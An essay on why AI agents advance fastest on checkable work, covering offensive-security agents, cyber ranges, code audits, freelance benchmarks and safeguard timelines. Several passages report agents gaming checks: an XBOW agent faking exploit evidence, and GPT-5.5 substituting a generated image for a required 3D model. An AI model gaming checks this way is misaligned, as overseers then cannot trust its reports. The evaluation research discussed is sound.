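A secret string is hard to fake, but many other checks are weaker. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt works at XBOW, which builds AI agents to find security flaws. In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, Dolan-Gavitt describes an agent that seemed to have read a password file on its target. A misplaced quotation mark had made it read the one on its own machine instead.

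Dolan-Gavitt points out that real flaws are rare, so even a fairly accurate AI judge could pass far more imaginary flaws than real ones.

XBOW therefore asks the agent for evidence and checks it with ordinary code. Where possible, it hides secret strings in the target, as ExploitGym does. Where it can't alter the target, it needs other kinds of proof, and agents have found ways to fake some of them. One checker opened a web address supplied by the agent and looked for a pop-up message, which was meant to show that the target site would run an attacker's code. XBOW had forgotten to restrict the kind of address, and an agent submitted one that contained the pop-up's code. The checker passed it even though the site had no flaw.

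Requiring stricter evidence reduces fakes but also excludes some real flaws. To confirm that an agent can read private files, a checker might ask for one well-known file, which the agent could fake. The checker could instead ask for a program that fetches any file it names, which is much harder to fake, but an agent that has found a real flaw may fail to write the program.

An agent can retrieve a genuine secret string without finding a flaw, because some home storage programs deliberately let their users read every file on the machine. Mistakes in a program's own access rules are as hard to check automatically with AI agents as they were with fuzzers. Someone first has to work out what each user should be able to see. XBOW's researchers can then hide secrets by hand in places that a given user shouldn't see, which helped an agent find a way around the access rules of Redmine, a project management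 program.

Dolan-Gavitt concluded that language models could not yet be trusted to confirm their own findings, but he expected that this might change. It has at least begun to change. In ExploitGym, two AI judges decided whether each exploit used the assigned flaw. One agreed with human experts in all 58 cases and the other in 56. The judges had an easier job than XBOW's agents, because the secret string had already shown that the exploit worked.

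### Moving through a network

An attacker can find flaws and build exploits offline, but as Heelan noted, an intruder has to do some of the searching live. Attackers can rehearse on the same commercial software the victim uses, but they usually can't copy the victim's setup.

AISI measures time horizons for cyber tasks on self-contained problems, so it tests longer attacks on simulated company networks, called ranges. Its first two ranges were small and undefended, and the agent began with access to the network. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. In tests reported in May 2026, a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the other range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

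AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved AISI's hardest range. The range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike in The Last Ones, AISI did not plant a weak route for the agent to find. Security experts reviewed the design.

The agents' goal was to take control of the research systems, and they proved success by recovering a scrambled form of the administrator's password, another secret that is easy to check. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and a fault in the testing equipment cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time, though AISI thought it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different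 instructions.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The agents proposed explanations for what they saw, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen agents do this in its earlier ranges.

The network had many of the defences that a careful company would use. Zorz lists three separate areas for corporate, management and research systems, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated protection on individual machines. But some important defences were missing:

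- Nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them, and neither was an AI system.
- A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off, because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- The machines lacked recent security updates, since their software dated from before September 2026.

A configuration error also let the agents reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, so they effectively started with a foothold. The network had no cloud services or real users, which gave the agents less to navigate but also fewer ways in.

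The absence of defenders matters most for the claim about checkable tasks, because defenders are the reason a real intrusion can't be reset. An agent in Zero Energy could make mistakes for 15 hours and keep going. On a real network, if each mistake had a 5% chance of alerting a defender who shut the agent out, the agent would still have access after 100 mistakes less than 1% of the time.

How often real defenders would notice the agents is uncertain. When AISI ran agents against a test copy of its own systems, one basic commercial alerting product flagged none of their activity. AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges, which would let it measure detection directly.

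The Zero Energy results are still strong evidence that agents can carry out a long attack with many different steps and no planted route. They also weaken the case for expecting a warning period in which agents succeed only occasionally. Agents went through such a period on The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 to 6 of 10 attempts. But on Zero Energy, OpenAI's models went from no successes with GPT-5.6 Sol to success in every completed run with GPT-6 Astra, which came out about two months later.

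### The record on real software

DARPA followed its 2016 hacking tournament with the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Seven automated systems, which combined language models with older tools such as fuzzers, searched real open-source software for planted flaws and tried to repair them. DARPA reported that the systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The 2016 systems had failed to break most of the programs they were given, which were much smaller.

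In 2024, Big Sleep, an AI agent built by Google, found an exploitable memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, before the affected version reached users. Google's researchers then tried to find the same flaw by fuzzing and had not succeeded after 150 hours of processor time. Fuzzers and AI agents can use the same test for a memory error, so the agent's advantage came from its ability to read the code and choose where to look.

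Anthropic's security researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 500 serious flaws and validated all of them. Nicholas Carlini, one of those researchers, described his method to Thomas Ptacek, who recounts it in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*. Carlini starts a separate run of the model for each file in a project and asks it to report an exploitable flaw. He then gives each report to a fresh run and asks whether the flaw is real. Almost all the resulting reports describe real flaws.

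The method is a simple run-time search that varies the starting file between attempts. It also finds flaws other than crashes and memory errors, such as a serious one in how Ghost, a popular program for publishing websites, handled database queries.

Later models have also exploited new flaws in established software. The security evaluator Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model found a previously unknown memory flaw in a widely used open-source database and wrote an exploit that could run code on the server. The flaw affected several versions, including the newest.

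The number of recorded flaws has risen sharply. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that the total for 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Yet the share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

The total number of flaws doubled and the share exploited stayed the same, so the number exploited also doubled, from fewer than 700 the year before to roughly 1,400. But if AI had mainly helped attackers, the share would probably have risen too. It may have stayed level because defenders found many of the additional flaws, or because attackers already had enough flaws to exploit but lacked time and access. The share for 2026 may still grow, since attacks can begin long after a flaw becomes public.

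### Will agents replace vulnerability researchers?

Ptacek argues that AI agents will take over most vulnerability research from humans. His reasons are that success can be clearly checked, that models have learned about published flaws and how large bodies of software fit together, and that an agent will keep trying for as long as someone pays. Finding a new flaw mostly means spotting a known type in unfamiliar code and working out whether an attacker can reach it.

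He thinks the largest effect will be on software that experts used to ignore. Skilled researchers were scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets such as browsers and phones. Printers, routers and hospital systems often had serious flaws, but few people who could find them thought it worth their time. With cheap agents, attackers can try everything.

Ptacek put his forecast to several experienced researchers. None disputed its direction, but two thought he had overstated it. One, at a large technology company, expected layered defences to keep exploits difficult even after agents had made flaws easy to find, and thought people who could use specialised program-analysis tools would have the advantage. The other agreed that agents would find working exploits almost everywhere, but expected these to be only variations on well-documented techniques. Many advanced techniques have never been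 written down, and agents might not be able to rediscover them.

The objection about defences has held up fairly well. In ExploitGym, standard protections stopped most exploits by every model that had more than one success. The objection about undocumented techniques now looks weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra can develop new ways to exploit flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, and AISI saw both Astra models do original research in Zero Energy. These results are hard to explain as pure repetition of published work, though neither shows that the models can match the best human specialists.

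Human experts also still had an advantage in one large contest in 2026. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams used AI agents, which suggests that strong researchers got more from the agents than weaker ones. Ptacek responds to such evidence by arguing that most exploit development requires persistence and ordinary programming skill more than deep insight. In his 15 years in the field, the most important findings tended to be boring. If that is typical, agents could do most of the work while a few people remain better at the hardest part.

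### Defenders can use the same check

If an exploit works before a repair and fails afterwards, that is good evidence that the repair helped. Defenders can give an agent a flaw and let it try repairs until one stops the exploit and the program still passes its ordinary tests. But a repair might block one exploit and leave another way to use the same flaw. While testing CyberGym, Wang and colleagues found 18 past repairs that were incomplete. The agents had produced inputs that still crashed the supposedly fixed software.

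A mathematical proof can close that gap for a precisely stated property. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. Anthropic's announcement, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, compares this with seL4, an operating system kernel whose verification took 20 person-years.

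Such proofs reduce the attacker's advantage in checking, but only for the inputs and properties they cover. One of the new proofs shows that certain test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof doesn't apply to larger inputs, and it wouldn't reveal a mistake in the rules about who may see which data.

Finding and repairing flaws now takes less time than getting the repairs into use. XBOW's agents searched thousands of publicly available software packages, and the company reported 174 flaws to the packages' maintainers, with about 650 more waiting. Dolan-Gavitt says the hardest part to automate was finding the maintainers and sending them the reports.

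Anthropic's public record of flaws its models found shows a similar delay. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) cites a VulnCheck review that counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Only about 4% of the total were marked as fixed, though some reports were presumably recent.

Maintainers, many of them volunteers, have to confirm each report and check that the repair doesn't break anything else. Then every organisation that uses the software has to install the new version. Browsers and phones usually update themselves, but *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* describes equipment in regional banks and hospitals that somebody has to restart in person. Until then, an attacker can still use the flaw, even if an agent found and repaired it in an afternoon.

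## Work without a cheap check: audits, freelance projects and occupational data

Exploits show what agents can do when there is an excellent check on their work. To see how much the check contributes, we need to know how similar agents do on work that only people can judge. Software is a convenient place to start, because researchers can score the same code both by running tests and by asking someone who would have to maintain it.

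### Code that passes its tests

In an August 2025 audit, METR compared test results with staff review on 18 open-source tasks, which had taken the projects' own maintainers 1.3 hours on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks without seeing the tests, and METR then ran the original programmer's tests on its work. The agent passed on 38% of attempts. METR's staff read 15 of its submissions and judged that none could be merged as it stood.

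Four of those 15 submissions had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and one did not do the job correctly. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix a submission that had passed, about a third of the time a maintainer had taken to do the whole task.

Not all of these faults arise because the work is hard to check. Someone has to read documentation to judge it, but an ordinary program can check formatting and measure how much of the code the tests cover. METR used a simple agent and says that better prompts or tools might have closed some of the gap. Work with several requirements is also harder to get entirely right. An agent that meets each of five independent requirements 80% of the time will meet all five only 33% of the time, even if each one is easy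 to check.

In a later and larger study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR had four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects review 296 AI-written contributions to 95 issues. The code came from five models, the newest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written it. They also reviewed human contributions that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its work accepted would score 50%.

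Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the contributions that passed the tests. The adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than the test scores. Some of the rejected code was only untidy, but some broke other parts of the program or failed to solve the problem.

The maintainers' scores also rose more slowly than the test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year. This fits the claim about pace, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR looked only at models that were state of the art when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and in one of the three projects the maintainers' scores rose faster. METR calls this weak evidence. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 counts against the claim, because it was mostly in code quality, which the tests do not measure.

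Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI warns that tests from real contributions can be too strict, because contributors wrote them to confirm one particular change. METR looked for this problem and found it in only one of 27 issues.

The two audits show that passing tests overstates how useful an agent's code is. They are weaker evidence on whether agents are unusually bad at what tests leave out, because any extra requirement lowers a score. The score for human contributions also fell, from 100% to 68%, under the same review. The agents also had only one attempt each, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and try again.

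### Freelance projects judged by people

The Remote Labor Index covers work further from software. Its 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for paying clients, come from fields such as architecture, product design, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. They dropped physical work, work that required dealing with other people, and work that could not be judged right away, such as raising a website's position in search results. They also dropped anything an evaluator could not inspect in a web browser, which ruled out back-end programming. The final set of projects covers 23 categories.

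An evaluator sees the client's brief, the input files, the professional's finished work and the AI's version. The AI succeeds if a reasonable client would accept its version and that version meets the brief at least as well as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics for each project, but found that work could satisfy a rubric and still fall below a professional standard. Evaluators making the simpler overall judgment agreed with one another more than 94% of the time.

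| Date | Best agent | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best at launch | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Better test conditions account for part of the rise. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. The agents in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which reported the 15.8% score, had up to 24 hours and over 30 professional programs. But the testers had already extended the time limit and added software before Opus 4.6 scored 4.2%, so those two changes cannot explain most of the later rise.

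The Center for AI Safety also gave each agent a critic, a second agent that opened the files, compared them with the brief as a demanding client would, and listed the faults. The first agent then revised its work until the critic accepted it or the money ran out. This is run-time search with an AI's opinion in place of an oracle. It helped because agents tend to overrate their own work.

An AI judge was much less reliable at deciding whether a project was finished. The Center for AI Safety built one, tuned it to match human verdicts on older models, and then tried it on newer ones. People accepted 6.3% of GPT-5.5's projects and the judge accepted 17.9%, so at least 65% of the judge's acceptances were wrong. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figure was at least 56%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom it was supposed to model in 3D. To catch this, a judge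 has to open the 3D file and inspect the model, and agents are still poor at operating 3D software. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, which may be enough for a critic.

### What the rise means for the claim

The freelance projects have no easy automatic check, so they offer a fair test of the claim that AI is better at work that has one. METR had estimated Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon for software at about 12 hours, yet the model completed only 4.2% of the freelance projects, whose median length was 11.5 hours. On its own, this is the gap we would expect if the claim were true.

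OpenAI's GDPval, another human-judged test, undermines that reading. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations and take a professional seven hours on average. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's. In the same month that Opus 4.6 led the Remote Labor Index with 4%, Brand and Burnham put the best GDPval score at 74%, counting ties. People judged both tests, so the lack of an automatic check cannot explain the gap. GDPval tasks are mostly research and writing, while the freelance projects mostly involve images, 3D models, sound and video, which language models handle less well. GDPval tasks are also shorter, but length does not seem to make the freelance projects hard. The Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on the projects that had taken people longest, which is also why nobody can calculate a sensible time horizon from the index.

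The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months is harder still to reconcile with the claim about pace. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists scores for that model and its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on many benchmarks, which allows a rough comparison using odds (the share of successes divided by the share of failures):

| Benchmark | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo Sim (simulated robotics) | 27.6% | 64.9% | 4.9 |
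| Chartography (reading charts) | 44.8% | 73.4% | 3.4 |
| Remote Labor Index (freelance projects) | 17.9% | 41.3% | 3.2 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | 32.4% | 49.1% | 2.0 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | 56.3% | 69.9% | 1.8 |
| OSWorld 2.1 (computer use) | 83.5% | 89.3% | 1.6 |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 (knowledge work, scored by rubric) | 61.5% | 66.1% | 1.2 |

The freelance projects, which people judge, improved more than coding or computer use, but less than simulated robotics and chart reading. The comparison is crude, because the same gain in ability can raise the odds of success more on one benchmark than on another. Also, about half of the index's rise came with this one model, since the next best in Anthropic's table, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 21.3%. Even so, if ease of automatic checking largely determined the pace of improvement, coding should have improved more than the freelance projects,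 but it improved less.

The index is good evidence against the strict view that rapid progress requires a program that can score the work. But a trained evaluator can still judge these projects fairly quickly by looking at them, because Mazeika and colleagues left out work whose results take time to appear. Developers could therefore collect human verdicts for training, at some expense, or use AI critics that are right often enough to help. The index contains nothing like the manager's product launch, which nobody can judge reliably for months.

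Agents also look less impressive when tested in a real workplace. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave agents jobs that staff at Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The agents had to gather context for themselves, whereas GDPval and the Remote Labor Index supply it in advance. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, scoring 65% on average against the staff's rubric. The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. As in the code audits, an agent can get most of a job right and still leave work for a person to finish.

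### Which jobs could AI practise?

A few hundred tasks can't represent a whole economy. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) tries to estimate how suitable every American occupation is for reinforcement learning. Its RL Feasibility Index covers 17,951 tasks from O*NET, the US government's database of what people do in each job.

Each task first has to pass a physical gate. If the task needs a body, as laying bricks does, it scores zero, because training of this kind takes place in software. A task that passes gets a score from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions, where 10 is ideal for training. The index is then

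RL = 100 × (S − 1)/9,

where S is the average of the eight scores. The scores below are illustrative and compare a payroll clerk checking timesheets with a chief executive choosing which product to launch:

| Dimension | Timesheets | Product launch |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: how definite a verdict on the result can be | 9 | 2 |
| Simulation: how cheaply software can copy the setting | 9 | 2 |
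| Observability: how much of the relevant information is digital | 8 | 3 |
| Variability: how alike one instance is to the next | 7 | 2 |
| Decision depth: how few linked decisions the task needs | 8 | 3 |
| Feedback: how often and how specifically results come back | 8 | 2 |
| Tools: whether the AI can use commands instead of a screen | 7 | 6 |
| Tangibility: whether there is a finished product to inspect | 9 | 4 |
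| Average (S) | 8.125 | 3 |
| **Index** | **79.2** | **22.2** |

An occupation's score is the average for its tasks, with more weight on the important ones.

Equal weights are a questionable choice. A task with the worst possible score for verification and perfect scores on the other seven dimensions would get 87.5, higher than any occupation in the study. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink defend the weights by saying that a task that is easy to verify but impossible to simulate is no better for training than one with the opposite problem. But that is a reason to multiply the scores or use the lowest one, because a task can average a high score despite one fatal weakness. Most of the dimensions are positively correlated, though, so such lopsided tasks are probably rare.

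The gate excluded 43.9% of the tasks. Data entry keyers scored highest, at 76, just ahead of proofreaders and payroll clerks. Among broad groups, computing and mathematical jobs averaged 56 and construction 8. By wage, scores were highest for fairly well-paid workers, in the eighth of ten bands. By seniority, they were lowest for executives. Tasks that passed the gate averaged only 5.2 out of 10 for verification, so much digital work lacks a clear check by this measure.

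AI models did all the scoring. The main results come from Gemini 3.8 Flash, and two other models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3, ranked occupations almost identically, with correlations of about 0.97. This agreement doesn't establish that the ranking is right, because models trained on similar text may share the same misconceptions about jobs. The models were also told to allow for methods that might plausibly exist within five years, so the index is partly a forecast. Nobody has yet tested it against what AI can do or what employers have automated.

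The gate leaves out robots. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, though mostly in limited settings. They are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks, and that share will take 40 years to reach 10% if robot prices fall as they have in the past. The omission therefore makes little difference for now.

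### Power plants and novels

The index is most useful where it disagrees with older measures. The best-known of these, by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, is based on whether a language model could halve the time a task takes. Across all occupations, the correlation between the two measures is 0.91, but much of this agreement comes from physical work, which scores low on both. Among tasks that pass the gate, the correlation falls to 0.38, and it is slightly negative when the comparison uses Eloundou's human ratings instead of an AI's.

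Power plant operators, gas plant operators and railway conductors score low on the older measure and high on the new one. Their work produces little text, but instruments show the results at once, the workers choose from a limited set of actions, and software can simulate the setting. Writers, editors and physicists show the reverse pattern once physical tasks are excluded. A language model can save them time, but their output is hard to verify or simulate.

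This disagreement could help to show whether good checks or plentiful training text matter more. Coding can't separate the two explanations, because code has both. If checks matter most, agents that have practised in simulators should become reliable at running a power plant before they can write a good novel, and if text matters most, the order should be reversed. GDPval suggests that text alone can make AI quite capable, because its research and writing tasks have no automatic check and scores were already high in February. The other half of the comparison would require testing agents in simulated control rooms. Job losses among operators would not be a valid measure, because safety rules could keep people in control rooms long after AI could do the work.

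Some disagreements between the two measures are less informative. Marriage and family therapists also score low on the older measure and above the median on the new one, although the scoring guide uses psychotherapy as an example of work that is hard to verify. They are only 5 to 7 points above the median, and the median is low because so many occupations are largely physical. The power plant operators are a more reliable example because they stay in the same group when the comparison uses only digital tasks.

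### Work that leaves no record

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) offers a third explanation for AI's strength at coding, which is that programmers leave a record of the work itself. A public code repository contains the program and the changes that produced it. For most other work, Reed argues, the internet contains only descriptions and advice. Training on such text is like trying to teach AlphaZero with chess commentary instead of games. A model can learn a lot about politics from a president's biography, but the book does not record the thousands of small decisions that won the election.

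A common reply is that future models will learn from far fewer examples. Reed answers that this doesn't help if there are no examples at all. Reed doesn't expect simulation to supply the missing examples either. Developers without access to the real task can't tell whether success in the simulator carries over to it, and a simulator can't contain facts that don't exist yet, such as customers' reactions to a product they haven't seen. Reed concludes that AI will master such work only after companies have used AI throughout the economy and collected the results.

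One of Reed's examples suggests that records matter less than he thinks. Claude can write persuasive strategy advice for the board game Dominion but does not play it very well. Dominion has a clear winner and software can simulate it with little compute, so an AI could learn it by playing against itself, as AlphaZero learned chess, without records of human games. Claude seems to lack practice, which a developer could supply. Reed's argument is much stronger for negotiations or elections, where developers have neither records nor an accurate simulator.

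The argument also has to account for the steep rise in scores on freelance projects since Reed published it in May 2026. Scores rose even though the internet holds plenty of finished animations and floor plans but few recordings of someone making them. Developers may have found enough practice material, or skill may have carried over from other tasks. Companies are also starting to create such recordings. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink note that Meta has begun to capture its employees' mouse movements, keystrokes and screenshots to train agents.

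Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, turn the idea that work produces training data into an economic model. In its simplest version, the productivity of machines at task i is

productivity = f × D^η,

where D is the data that past work on the task has produced, η is a number between 0 and 1 that makes each extra piece of data less useful than the last, and f reflects how readily the task yields useful data. Farboodi and colleagues suggest that tasks which are easy to verify have a higher f. Firms use machines for a task once that is cheaper than employing people, and doing the task produces more data, which makes the machines better at it.

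Suppose η is 0.5 and one task has twice the f of another. The second task then needs four times as much data to reach the same productivity. If firms always divide their spending equally between the two tasks, the first eventually accumulates four times as much data, and machines become and remain four times as productive at it. Easy verification then creates a lasting productivity gap, but in the long run machines improve at the same proportional rate on both tasks. This resembles the pattern in METR's time horizons. If firms can very easily substitute one task's output for another's, the gap can grow without limit, because they keep shifting work towards the tasks that machines already do well.

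With transfer, data from one task also helps with others. If chains of such links connect the whole economy, every task in the model is eventually automated. But if the links out of a well-connected core are weak, machines take over the core quickly while people continue to do most other work. The last tasks also take a very long time to automate, because the share done by people shrinks as a power of time. Machines could do those tasks, but people remain cheaper. The model does not include estimates of how much verifiability raises f or how strong the links are, and both are needed to determine whether checkable work is automated sooner.

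### The cost of checking finished work

A good score does not mean that a firm can safely use an agent, because someone may still have to verify what it produces. Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, the economists behind *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give each task two separate costs:

- cost to automate = complexity / (computing power × available knowledge)
- cost to verify = expert's wage × delay before the outcome is known / expert's experience

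Doubling computing power halves the first cost and does nothing to the second. More experienced experts can verify faster, but they also charge more, and if their wages rise faster than their speed, verification becomes more expensive. Comparing the first cost with a worker's wage, and the second with what a firm is willing to spend on checking, gives four kinds of work:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
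|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Wei's law implies that few tasks should fall in the runaway risk zone, since AI should be slow to learn what is hard to verify. Catalini, Hui and Wu expect this zone to grow. In their equations, the delay before an outcome appears affects only the cost to verify, so AI can become cheap to use for work whose results nobody will know for years. They predict that competition will push firms to use agents for such work anyway, and that hidden mistakes will build up.

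The economists' formula probably exaggerates the cost of delay. Taken literally, it implies that an outcome that takes a year to appear costs thousands of times as much to verify as one that takes an hour, although nobody spends the whole year checking. The economists justify this by counting the time during which the expert is responsible for an undetected mistake. Their basic distinction is still sound, and the freelance projects illustrate it. An agent can now produce an acceptable result on 41% of the projects, but a client who can't tell which results are acceptable has to pay someone to inspect them all.

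It also offers an explanation for which AI products became popular first. They wrote short passages of text or code and made pictures, which a user can check in seconds. A firm's use of AI may therefore reflect how easily its staff can check the output as much as what the AI can do.

### Productivity and jobs so far

Early productivity evidence showed how misleading benchmarks could be. In a trial METR published in 2025, experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, even though the best models at the time could resolve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified issues on their own. METR thinks the gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers makes the slowdown slightly less surprising. The trial's models are long out of date, so it is weak evidence about the effect of today's agents.

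Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that by early 2026 generative AI was worth an estimated $172 billion a year to American consumers beyond what they paid for it, 54% more than a year before. This estimate measures how much people value the tools, not whether workers produce more per hour, and it does not separate help with checkable work from help with anything else.

Companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, equal to less than a tenth of 1% of American jobs. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites this count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. The count leaves out cuts that companies made without naming AI and people they never hired, but it may include cuts they would have made anyway.

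If AI were replacing people mainly in checkable work, occupations with high RL feasibility should be losing jobs faster than others. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink did not test this directly, but they matched their index to about 94 million job records from October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, and again from November 2025. The pattern of scores across wages and seniority was nearly the same on both dates, so any loss of highly scored jobs by then was too small, or too evenly spread, to change it. This is a weak test, since many workers could have moved or lost their jobs without altering those averages.

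Freelance work should show AI's effects early, because clients can switch from a person to an AI without dismissing anyone. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork from November 2026, found that demand was shifting between kinds of work and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. Some clients were therefore paying people more to work on AI-related projects, but freelancers whose work AI can now do unaided may still have lost work. The study appeared in the same month as the 41.3% score on the Remote Labor Index, so it came too early to show how clients will respond to a model that can complete about two in five projects.

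## Forecasting which dangerous capabilities come first

GPT-6 Astra fits the claim about order well. In September 2026 OpenAI placed it in the company's highest category of cyber risk, yet Anthropic's November results put the same model at only about 21% on the Remote Labor Index. But this is a single case, observed after the event. A forecast has to rank capabilities before they arrive, using only what we know about the tasks. The table below rates five of them on the conditions that mattered most in the theory:

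| Capability | Speed of check | Reset | False accepts | Irreversible failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit development | Seconds | Complete, on a private copy | Very rare if the target hides a secret string | None, since nobody sees the failures |
| Intrusion into defended networks | Seconds per step, hours or days for the whole attack | Complete in a simulator, impossible in the victim's network | Rare for access, common for stealth, since an intruder can't see a silent alarm | Frequent: one alarm can end the attack |
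| AI research and development | Seconds for a program's speed, weeks for a large training run | Complete, but large experiments need the same computing power again | Common: a better score may be noise or reward hacking | Rare, apart from wasted computing time |
| Mass persuasion | Minutes for a survey answer, months or years for votes | New people for each attempt | Common: a reported change of mind may not last | Slight for one conversation, larger if someone exposes a campaign |
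| Biological weapons assistance | Weeks or months of laboratory work | New materials and more time for each attempt | Common: success at one step doesn't show that the rest would work | Possible: accidents or arrest |

Exploit development does best in every column, so it should come first. Intrusion probably comes second, because developers can train agents on simulated networks with fast and accurate checks. AI research should come third, since some of it is easy to check but much of it isn't. Persuasion should come fourth, because checking it is noisy and requires people, and biological weapons assistance should come last.

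The order of the middle three is much less certain. If Greenblatt is right that checking during the task matters more than checking during training, AI research should overtake intrusion, because a researcher, unlike an intruder, can rerun a failed attempt. The firm predictions are that exploits come before intrusions and that biology comes last.

### Biology got its safeguards first

One way to test this order is to look at when AI companies decided that a capability needed extra protection. Anthropic and OpenAI both have policies that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches, or might have reached, a set level of danger:

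| Date | Company | Domain | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Biological and similar weapons | Released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 protections, the first model to have them |
| June 2025 | OpenAI | Biology | Described new safeguards as its models approached the High threshold |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | Biology | Treated ChatGPT agent as High |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Cyber | Treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High |
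| August 2026 | OpenAI | Cyber | Could not rule out that Astra was Critical, the level above High |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Cyber | Released GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model |

Biology reached OpenAI's High level seven months before cyber did, which contradicts the forecast. But these dates reflect decisions about risk, which might come in a different order from the capabilities for several reasons.

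The High thresholds for biology and cyber measure different abilities. A model reaches the biology threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help with making a known biological or chemical threat, so good advice is enough even if a person does all the work. The cyber threshold is about what the model can do by itself. To reach it, a model has to remove an existing bottleneck in large-scale attacks, for example by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Anthropic's policy in May 2025 had no formal cyber threshold, so no level of cyber ability could have triggered its new protections.

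The Critical cyber threshold is higher still. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model meets it if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, reached only the High threshold.

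Precaution also brought the biology date forward. Anthropic applied the stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer show that the model was safely below the threshold, although it had not established that the model needed them. The protections are meant to stop misuse and to keep sophisticated criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing the model. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) adds that Anthropic had begun preparing them for future models when its best model at the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them.

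Slow checking should delay biological capabilities, but it also makes them hard to rule out, so a careful company is more likely to take this kind of precaution. An evaluator can find out in an afternoon whether a model can exploit a given flaw, but finding out whether it can help a novice in a laboratory takes months, and by then the company may have released the next model. Precaution can't explain the whole gap, though, because OpenAI's first High rating for cyber was also precautionary.

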